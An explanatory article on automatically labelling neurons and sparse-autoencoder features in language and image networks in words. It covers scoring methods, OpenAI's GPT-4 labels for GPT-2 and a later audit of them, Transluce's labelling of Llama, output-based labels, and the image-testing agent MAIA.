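# Automated natural-language labelling of neurons and when an explanation is accepted

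## How a neuron is labelled and what a label claims

A neural network consists of many units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the network's input. Neuron labelling means describing in ordinary words what makes a neuron's number rise, such as "apostrophes" or "dog faces". It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. People used to write the labels, which the literature mostly calls "explanations", by hand after looking through the inputs a neuron responds to most. Large networks have far too many units for that, so language models now do most of the writing and much of the checking. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million units of the language model GPT-2 would cost about 1,300 dollars with an open model, compared with about 200,000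 dollars with earlier methods.

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) imagine a chest X-ray model whose diagnosis of pneumonia seems to rest on a neuron labelled "lung opacity". If that neuron actually responds to one hospital's markings, the label misleads clinicians who rely on it. They want a label to be faithful, so that it matches the neuron's behaviour across the whole range of inputs and not only on the sample tested. They also want it to be stable, by which they mean that different datasets produce the same label. A stricter sense of stability also requires the label to stay the same when the random seed or the labelling model changes.

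### Neurons, activations and features

For the purpose of labelling, a neuron is a function: an input goes in and a number, the activation, comes out. In a language model there is one number for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A neuron in an image network often gives a grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture, and researchers average the grid or take its highest value when they need a single figure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the idea with six animal pictures and a hypothetical neuron that is active only on pets. With invented activations, it might behave like this:

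| Input | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An activation of 2 or more counts as active here. The six pictures are a small probing dataset, the fixed set of inputs on which researchers record a neuron's activations. The two dog pictures are the neuron's top-activating examples.

Real neurons are seldom this tidy. Many are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, work from the hypothesis that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, and so stores them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. To recover those directions they train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds the activations of the first from a short list of ingredients.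 From a vector of activations $x$ it computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

and training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many ingredients at once, so most entries of $c$ end up at zero. Each row of $M$ is a direction called a feature, and the matching entry of $c$ is that feature's activation on the input. Researchers can then label a feature just as they would a neuron, usually with better results: Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels of features scored well above labels of neurons.

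The choice of probing dataset limits which features can be labelled. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the language model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 per cent of the features in each 131,000-feature autoencoder never activated. With text closer to the training data, only 1 per cent never activated.

### From examples to an accepted label

To label a neuron, researchers usually pick inputs that activate it, often only those that do so most strongly, and show them to a language model, called the explainer, which proposes a label. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B forty snippets of 32 tokens each and asked for a concise description of the common pattern. They marked the active tokens in each snippet and listed their activation strengths after it.

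The next step is to choose stimuli, the inputs used to test the candidate label. Researchers can draw them from a dataset, or have a model generate new ones or edit existing ones. Oikarinen and colleagues want these inputs to differ from the ones the explainer used, since a label can fit a small sample by accident. Near-miss stimuli, which resemble the labelled concept but lack it, are especially useful. For the label "pet", a near miss could be a wolf. EleutherAI considered randomly chosen counterexamples a weak check on whether a label is too broad, and experimented with texts that activate features whose directions are close to that of the labelled feature.

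Some methods end there. Others return the results to the explainer, get a revised label and test again. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes this loop as perhaps the main advance of MAIA, an agent that chooses images and looks at the resulting activations before planning its next experiment. A loop needs a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds or a score that no longer rises. Accepting the label is a separate decision, because a loop that runs out of rounds may end with a label no better than its first.

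### What a label claims

To label a neuron "pets" is to claim that it activates on all inputs that show pets and only on those. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test labels in this sense in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Such a label can be wrong in two separate ways. The neuron may fail to activate on some inputs that fit the label, which lowers precision, the share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron. It may also activate on inputs that do not fit, which lowers recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the label.

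On the pets neuron, the label "animal" is too broad. It fits all six pictures, but only three activate the neuron, so recall is perfect and precision is one half. "Cat" is too narrow. It fits one picture that activates the neuron but leaves out the two dogs that also do, so recall is one third. The error in "dog" is harder to detect, because an explainer shown only the two strongest examples would very likely propose that label, and any check limited to strong activations would confirm it. The only evidence against it is the cat, which has an activation of 3.

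Paulo and colleagues found the same problem in a test on more than 500 features. Labels written only from top-activating examples were concise and good at ruling out text that did not activate the feature, but they missed many weaker activations. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths did better on these, though some were too broad to be very useful. Labels for polysemantic neurons are especially likely to be too narrow, because an explainer can easily find one of the neuron's meanings and miss the rest.

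A label can describe what triggers a neuron or what the neuron does to the network's output, and the two descriptions can differ. Cunningham and colleagues examined a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the model's computation, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as in "let's". The feature could therefore be labelled "apostrophes" for its trigger or "predicts an s" for its effect. The link between the two is clear here, but some triggers have no short description. EleutherAI found a feature active on assorted function words and punctuation, which the explainer could barely interpret until it was also given the words that the feature makes more likely: "she", "her" and "herself".

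Testing a label that describes a feature's effects requires intervening on the feature. Paulo and colleagues alter the feature while the model generates text, then measure how much the altered text, compared with ordinary output, raises the probability that a second model assigns to the label. On average, features whose trigger labels scored poorly did slightly better on this test. A feature with a low trigger score may therefore be meaningful but better described by its effects. Most published labels and the standard scores deal with triggers.

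### How researchers score a label

The simplest scores ignore how strong an activation is. Let $A$ be the set of inputs, or image regions, on which the neuron is active, and $C$ the set that fits the label. Their overlap, or intersection over union, is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

It reaches 1 only when the two sets coincide, so a label loses points both for being too broad and for being too narrow.

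The simulation score keeps the strengths. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced it for text: a language model that sees the label, but not the real activations, predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $s_i$ and the real activations $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

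A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in step with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relation. When Cunningham and colleagues scored the first five features of one autoencoder, the scores ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a label about the number 5. Because most units are inactive on most text, researchers often compute the score on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts, a shortcut that favours broad labels.

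In detection and fuzzing, the scoring model answers yes-or-no questions instead, which Paulo and colleagues found at least five times cheaper than simulation. In detection, the model reads the label and a few texts, then picks out the texts that activate the feature. EleutherAI used fifty activating texts for each feature, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and twenty random texts that do not activate it. In fuzzing, every text activates the feature and has some tokens marked, and the model has to say whether the marked tokens are the active ones. A label that names the right words but ignores the context they need can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, which is a reason to run both. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, fuzzing agreed best with human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

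AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a random input with the labelled concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(a_i > a_j), \qquad i \in C,\ j \notin C$$

with ties counting half. A useless label gets about 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version "inverse AUC" and keep the plain name for the reverse test, in which the label has to predict whether the neuron is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also reports detection and fuzzing as AUC, computed from the scoring model's answers.

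The mean activation difference, or MAD, measures the size of the gap. It is the average activation on inputs that show the concept, minus the average on control inputs, in units of the controls' standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_{C} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{control}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{control}}}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues leave out the division.

For the pets neuron, if the simulated activation is 1 for a picture that fits the label and 0 for one that does not, the scores are:

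| Label | IoU | Simulation | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 7.8 |
| dog | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| animal | 0.50 | – | – | – |

"Animal" has no value in three columns because every picture shows an animal, so there are no controls. "Dog" gets a perfect AUC score, which is a small example of the kind of blind spot that Oikarinen and colleagues looked for when they tested 18 such measures.

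In generation scoring, a model writes texts that fit the label, and the score is the number that activate the neuron. EleutherAI asked for ten sentences per label and found that, for a significant fraction of labels, the model failed to produce activating text. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to vision, using AUC and MAD to compare generated images with control images. Generation scoring tests only the first of a label's two claims, that inputs fitting the label activate the neuron. The label "cat" would therefore pass for a neuron that responds to pets in general, because pictures of cats would activate it.

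### Early methods

The first automatic system chose its labels from a fixed list. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which the location of each concept was marked, mostly at pixel level, and compared every neuron of an image network with 1,197 concepts. They counted a neuron as active on the top 0.5 per cent of image locations, computed the intersection over union (IoU) of those locations with each concept's regions, and accepted the best match if its IoU exceeded 0.04. This early acceptance rule was lenient, since the regions needed to share little more than 4 per cent of their combined area. Among neurons in one network's last convolutional layer that people could interpret themselves, raters accepted 71 per cent of the system's labels and 91 per cent of human ones. The system could not produce a label for a concept missing from the collection.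 MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) presented in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, writes free text instead. A captioning model trained on 60,000 human descriptions of some 20,000 neurons receives the 15 top-activating images, and the system gives higher scores to descriptions that are likely for those images but unlikely for neurons in general. Free text can describe a neuron that is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone, though MILAN also made errors, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

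*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without human annotation. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to score every probing image against 20,000 common English words, then gives each neuron the word whose scores best match its activations. The method labelled five layers of a standard image network in four minutes, and in a check of 500 neurons about 65 per cent of the labels were a good match. Later work uses CLIP-Dissect and the systems before it mainly as baselines. Each picks the description that best matches one fixed probing dataset, without testing it on new stimuli or revising it. General-purpose language models took their place. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2 and then predict activations from those labels. Agents such as MAIA later generated and edited images to test their own labels.

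## GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2, and what a later audit found

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released labels for 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 both wrote and graded the labels. The team also published the activations, scores and code, so other researchers could test the labels in ways the original scoring had not. An audit of the highest-scoring labels appeared four months later.

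### How GPT-4 wrote and graded a label

The neurons all belong to GPT-2's 48 feed-forward layers, which have 6,400 neurons each. These layers process each token separately after the attention layers have gathered its context. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations on a single token. (Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 excerpts, of which GPT-4 saw the top 20.) GPT-4 received the excerpts with each token listed next to its activation, and replied with a short description.

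A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then made the predictions for the simulation score, using other excerpts. Each prediction was an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gave each number (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*).

Among the neurons the team found was one they called the "don't stop" neuron. Suppose that such a neuron activates on "stop" only when a negation comes before it, and that GPT-4 labels it "the word 'stop'". With invented activations, and with "don't" counted as one token, a top-activating excerpt might look like this:

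| Token | We | don't | stop | for | lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.99, although the label leaves out the negation.

Bills and colleagues also wanted to know whether the correlation reflected the neuron's role in the network. They ran GPT-2 with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for this ablation score:

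$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is GPT-2's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is averaged here over the tokens. The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if this does no better than fixing the neuron at its average. Because this score takes a lot of compute, the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, in case the simulator was relying on cues in the wording that mean nothing to people.

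### Scores and model size

Bills and colleagues found just over 1,000 neurons with a score of 0.8 or more, about one in 300. They considered most of these not very interesting, and also found interesting neurons that GPT-4 had not explained well. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average score of only 0.15. Scores fell in the deeper layers. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 label a random sample of the same neurons and used a different OpenAI model as the simulator. The average was 0.12, so the low scores were not limited to one simulator.

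Scores rose slowly as explainers became more capable, and even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Lee and colleagues found that, with OpenAI's original prompt, labels for random neurons scored 0.10 on average when GPT-3.5 wrote them and 0.12 when GPT-4 did. With a simpler prompt that listed only the strongly activating tokens, both models averaged 0.12, so the stronger explainer did not help once the data was easier to read.

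The size of the model under study had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, with scores dropping steeply as that model grew. Bills and colleagues suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. The drop is a serious obstacle to their stated goal of using such labels to look for safety problems in OpenAI's largest models.

Some of the difficulty may come from labelling single neurons. The team also tried labelling directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated these steps. In one layer the resulting directions averaged a score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. This shows that GPT-2 has directions that a short label describes well. It is weaker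 evidence that GPT-2 uses them, because the procedure adjusts each direction to fit its label.

### Revising a label with counterexamples

The excerpts used to write a label seldom show where it fails, so Bills and colleagues added a revision step. GPT-4 writes possible counterexamples to its label, GPT-2 processes them, and GPT-4 rewrites the label using the neuron's activations. For the label "the word 'stop'", GPT-4 might write "The bus stop is closed" and "They won't stop". If the neuron is active on "stop" only in the second sentence, a better label would be "the word 'stop' after a negation".

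In announcing the work, Bills and colleagues reported that revision raised scores but did not say by how much. Revision supplies sentences that fit the label but fail to activate the neuron, which more top-activating excerpts cannot provide. It works only if GPT-4 generates the right sentences. Even when a revision removes a real error, the score may not improve, because it changes only if the scoring excerpts contain a case of that error. Later agents for language-model features, such as SAGE, build their whole procedure around tests of this kind.

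### Why top-activating text flatters broad labels

In the "stop" example, every top-activating excerpt contains a negation followed by "stop", so the labels "the word 'stop'" and "the word 'stop' after a negation" lead to the same predictions and the same score. To separate them, the scoring text has to include "stop" without a negation. If the neuron's real activations are 0 throughout "The bus stop is closed" and the broad label leads to a prediction of 10 on "stop", adding this excerpt to the one in the table lowers the broad label's score from 0.99 to 0.65, while the narrower label's score stays at 0.99.

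The published scores rest on ten excerpts per neuron, five top-activating and five random, and the random ones are there to penalise labels that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the audit by Huang and colleagues, includes a short calculation of how often they succeed. Take a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the score reveals this only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts do, the probability is

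$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With one excerpt in a thousand, the chance is 0.5 per cent, and in the other 99.5 per cent of cases the label can get a perfect score. Random excerpts expose a label such as "common verbs", whose false predictions would turn up in almost any text, but they rarely expose one that is only slightly too broad. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad, naming a general category where a more specific term would have fitted the data better.

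Scoring on random text alone measures how well the label predicts the neuron in ordinary use. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were generally low on random text and more encouraging on the mixed set. Random text includes the weaker activations that top excerpts leave out, and for a polysemantic neuron it can include meanings that the label doesn't cover. But a small random sample may contain no activations, which leaves the correlation undefined, or only a handful, which makes the estimate unreliable. A larger random sample solves that problem, but near misses are still as rare in it as in ordinary text, so someone testing a label's limits has to search for them or write them.

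### The audit's observational test

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons whose labels scored 0.8 or more, and drew 300 of these at random. They tested whether each label was too broad and whether it was too narrow.

To find text that fits the label but leaves the neuron inactive, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by the label and put each into a sentence. To find text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for activating tokens and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on labels about spelling, so they used a program for those. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent valid, and excluded those that were wrong or ambiguous.

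Precision was 0.64. Recall was 0.50, so on average half of the activating text did not fit the label. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero for neurons paired with labels at random.

Some of GPT-4's labels were inaccurate. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "years, specifically four-digit years", activated on 1959 but not on 2003. If GPT-4 had seen that this neuron did not activate on 2003, it could have written a narrower label.

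The original score's correlation with F1 was −0.1 across the 300 sampled labels, all of which had scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, a higher score is no reason to trust a label more. The result does not show that the score is uninformative across all 307,200 neurons, because a correlation over so narrow a range is likely to be weak.

The audit also tested whether several neurons with similar labels jointly represent a concept that none of them represents well alone. It trained a simple classifier, a weighted sum of activations, to predict whether text fitted a given label. F1 rose to 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning, compared with 0.69 for 16 neurons chosen at random. The extra neurons helped, but choosing them by their labels made little difference.

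### The audit's intervention test

A neuron can respond to a concept without the network using that response. Huang and colleagues therefore asked whether changing neurons with a given label would change GPT-2's behaviour as expected from the label.

The audit used tasks that GPT-2 solves without error, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". While the model processed this sentence, the audit replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The audit measured the percentage of sentence pairs for which the answer changed as predicted.

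Because a single neuron was unlikely to control an answer, they also changed the activations of groups of neurons. They chose four common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that covered about 80,000 of the labels. The tasks included converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task they ranked a layer's neurons in three ways: by how strongly GPT-4's labels and scores tied them to the concept, by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences, and at random. They then replaced the activations of the top 1 per cent, 6 per cent and so on, up to the whole layer.

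On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about the same effect as neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than choosing neurons by their activations. In GPT-2's first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for 80 per cent of the layer's effect. The layer therefore contained neurons that mattered for the task, but the labels did not help to find them.

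### What can be said for the labels

The observational test counts a neuron as active at any value above zero, so a faint activation on an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. GPT-4 did not have enough information to write labels that meet this standard, because it worked from each neuron's strongest activations. Bills and colleagues said only that a score of 0.8 meant the label accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour at the top of its range. A label can be right about that part of the range and still fail the audit. This is a better defence against low recall than against low precision, because if "Thursday" does not activate a neuron labelled "days of the week" at all, the label is wrong about Thursday wherever the threshold is set.

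GPT-3.5's lists give common and rare examples of a concept equal weight, but the common ones dominate in ordinary text. A label that fails on rare colour words might therefore make fewer mistakes in practice than its precision suggests. Ordinary text is a fair standard for browsing neurons, but a safety check may depend on the rare cases.

The labels' vague wording makes any verdict on them less certain. More than 30 per cent contain the phrase "related to", and many take the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether question marks count. An auditor who reads a label broadly will find more text that fits it without activating the neuron. A narrow reading leaves more of the activating text outside the label. This ambiguity excuses some individual errors, but it hardly counts in the labels' favour, since two users could read the same label differently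 and neither could tell whether it had failed. For this reason, Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is the right medium and suggest a formal one, such as a programming language.

The labels were meant to describe what activates a neuron, not what effect it has, so the intervention test may be an unfair measure of them. Bills and colleagues listed this among the method's limits, with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might prepare a capital letter for the next word or help to count sentences, and its label would be the same. The audit found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer as predicted, so part of the failure may come from studying neurons one at a time. But neurons selected by their activations did have an effect as a group. Since the labels are meant to summarise activations, selecting by accurate labels should have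 worked nearly as well, apart from the advantage the activation ranking gained from using the test sentences themselves.

The 300 audited labels had a mean F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for random labels. According to the audit, they have some value as hypotheses to investigate but should not be relied on for decisions. They came from the best-scoring 0.6 per cent of all the labels, so the rest already had lower scores before the audit.

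### Sampling many labels and keeping the best

A year later, Choi and colleagues at the interpretability start-up Transluce applied a cheaper and more thorough version of the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 458,752 feed-forward neurons. They produced many candidate labels for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score, whereas Bills and colleagues had tried to improve a label by rewriting it. Choi and colleagues varied the prompt between candidates, each time showing the explainer 10 to 20 top-activating excerpts with the important tokens marked.

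Candidate labels for the same neuron can score very differently. Five labels for one neuron in the last layer ranged from 0.01, for "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", to 0.86, for a list of word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The average score of the best candidate rises quickly over the first few samples and then levels off. It follows a power law closely enough that results for up to 25 samples predicted those for 50.

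Scoring so many candidates with a large general-purpose model would have been too expensive, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulator. They also trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the best of 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons. After training, 50 samples gave as good a result as about 150 had before. For the full set, they took the best of 25 labels per neuron, which cost about 4.6 US cents per neuron.

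For comparison with human labels, an expert who was also one of the authors labelled 100 random neurons. The expert could revise each label after seeing the simulator's score, and tried about three per neuron. On new excerpts, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the automatic label scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The trained simulator may have favoured the automatic labels, because it was trained on similar ones. A larger Llama model without this training gave lower scores and a smaller lead, with 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's.

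Taking the best of many scores can also reward luck. The team checked for this by scoring the winning labels on excerpts not used in the selection, and the average fell by only 0.04. Luck therefore explained little of the winning scores, but the check did not remove the bias towards broad labels, because each set of excerpts had 20 top-activating texts and 5 random ones. No candidate label was tested against a near miss written to refute it. When the team began using the labels in a tool for investigating Llama's behaviour, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and concluded that they needed a score that measured precision.

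Transluce's labels for Llama's neurons scored far higher than OpenAI's did for GPT-2's, even though Llama is the larger model. This does not overturn the earlier finding that larger models are harder to label, because the excerpts, prompts and simulator also changed. Transluce set no minimum score for accepting a label, so each neuron received the best of its 25 candidates even if that label scored only 0.1.

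### Labels for what a feature does

The audit's intervention test had shown how little trigger labels can reveal about effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote labels from the effects directly. One of their methods multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final state into word scores:

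$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

The tokens that the feature promotes have the highest entries in $\mathbf{w}$, and the tokens it suppresses have the lowest. In one method, an explainer writes a label based on the top and bottom 50 tokens. Another method raises the feature's activation while the model processes 32 short prompts, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method requires searching a large corpus for text that activates the feature.

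The researchers compared these labels with ordinary trigger labels on 9,600 sparse-autoencoder features and 2,560 neurons from four language models. In the trigger test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is easy for a broad label because it includes no near misses. In the effect test, the researchers raised the feature's activation during text generation and did the same for two random features. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

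Trigger labels were better at describing what triggers a neuron, and output-based labels were better at describing its effects, often by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Transluce's labels described triggers best of all, but the output-based labels still beat them on effects. Transluce's labels had been chosen from many candidates by simulation score, which improved only what that score measures, how well a label describes triggers.

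Labels that combined the two kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests, with gains of 6 to 10 per cent over the best single method on Gemma 2. For example, one feature activates mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes words about war. Either description is misleading alone, but together they point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also compared trigger and output labels for 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. They found that 41 per cent of the pairs were similar and 13 per cent had no clear connection. In the rest, the output label was either more general than the trigger label or described another aspect of the feature.

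Features that never activated on the dataset cannot be labelled by what triggers them, but they can still be labelled by their outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 and tried to activate them with sentences written from the labels and with random combinations of the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. They succeeded for 62 per cent of the features in the residual stream, the running state passed between the model's layers, but for only 9 per cent of those in its feed-forward layers. Among the features they activated, sentences written from the labels worked for 12 per cent, while a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough for 73 per cent. Most of the success therefore came from the token lists and is little evidence that the labels were right.

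## MAIA: an agent that tests labels with generated and edited images

GPT-4 tried to refute its own labels for GPT-2 neurons by writing new sentences, but labels for neurons in an image network have to be tested with new pictures. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, tools to make such pictures and run them through the network. This agent, MAIA, proposes several labels for a neuron, designs an experiment to tell them apart, reads the activations and chooses the next test.

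The same MIT group had tried the idea a year earlier without images. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues built *FIND* (2023), a benchmark of functions that resemble small parts of trained networks. The researchers know how each function works, so they can check whether a description is correct. An agent chooses inputs, such as "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru", sees only what the function returns, and then describes the function in words. The group compared such agents with methods that cannot choose inputs, and concluded that language models alone were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability tasks reliably. MAIA also tries inputs and revises its description in a cycle, but adds tools for working with images.

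### How MAIA runs an experiment

MAIA writes each experiment as a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program and returns the results, including any images. The program can call these tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | finds the 15 images in a standard photo collection, the ImageNet validation set, that activate the neuron most |
| `text2image` | generates images from written prompts with the image generator Stable Diffusion |
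| `edit_images` | generates an image, changes one thing in it with the editing model Instruct-Pix2Pix, and returns both versions |
| `neuron` | gives the neuron's highest activation in each image and highlights the region responsible |
| `describe_images`, `summarize_images` | ask a second copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the earlier experiments, what the highlighted regions show |
| `log_experiment` | saves the results for later steps |

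A program that tests whether a neuron responds to bow ties could look like this:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    portrait = ["a man in a plain white shirt"]
    change = ["replace the shirt collar with a bow tie"]
    pair, titles = tools.edit_images(portrait, change)
    values, regions = system.neuron(pair)
    notes = tools.describe_images(regions, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(values, regions, titles, notes)
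```

MAIA often starts with the top-activating images. It is instructed to list several hypotheses at different levels of detail and to test all of them. After each program, it updates the list and writes the next program. If a neuron responds to unrelated things, the final label should name them all, joined by "or".

MAIA chooses which results to log, and its later steps can use only those results. Someone checking a label would therefore need the full run to see whether MAIA left out a contrary result.

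### The bow-tie neuron

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes this process for one neuron. The images that activated it most showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible explanations, then generated and edited images to test each one separately. When it added a bow tie to an image of a face, the neuron's activation rose.

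The hypotheses make the same prediction for the top-activating images but different predictions for the edits:

| Test | If the neuron responds to expressions | If it responds to chins | If it responds to ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating portraits | high | high | high |
| Add a bow tie to a face | no change | no change | rise |
| Replace a bow tie with a plain shirt | no change | no change | fall |

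The edit left the chin and expression unchanged, so neither explains the rise. The neuron might still respond to a bow tie only when a neck or human face is also present. Rott Shaham and colleagues show MAIA testing different settings by generating images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. To find out whether "bow tie" is too narrow a label, MAIA would also have to test similar objects, such as a long necktie or a ribbon of the same colour.

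### What an edit shows that top-activating images cannot

Ties, collars, necks and suits usually appear together in photographs of people in formal clothes, so more top-activating images of this kind cannot show which of the four the neuron responds to.

An edit breaks this link by changing one element and leaving the others as they were. If $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the edited one and $a$ the neuron's activation, the effect of the edit is

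$$\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

If the activation clearly rises when MAIA adds an element to an image, that element is enough to raise it in that setting. A clear fall after MAIA replaces an element shows that the activation depended on the original. MAIA can also try combinations that a photo collection is unlikely to contain, such as a horse with antelope horns.

This reasoning holds only if the editor changes nothing else. A single pair of images is also weak evidence about other settings, so a general claim needs the average of $\Delta$ over many different originals. MAIA's instructions include neither this average nor any statistical test, and MAIA judges the differences by reading them.

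MAIA edits the input image, whereas Huang and colleagues changed activations inside GPT-2. Even a label that MAIA's edits support therefore describes only what triggers the neuron.

### The test on real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA label 100 neurons in each of three image networks: ResNet-152, a conventional classifier; DINO, which learns from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. They compared MAIA with MILAN, which labels a neuron by captioning a fixed set of the images that activate it most. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools and instructions as MAIA. These eight typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and as many as 39 for the hardest.

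Nobody knows the correct label for a real neuron, so the researchers measured how well each label predicted activations on new images:

1. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly and seven for unrelated images. For the label "intricate masks", these included a Venetian mask and a red bus.
2. The researchers pooled the prompts from MAIA, MILAN and the experts, which gave 42 per neuron.
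3. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts in the pool that fitted the label best and the seven that fitted it least.
4. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew the pictures, and the researchers recorded the neuron's average activation on each set of seven.

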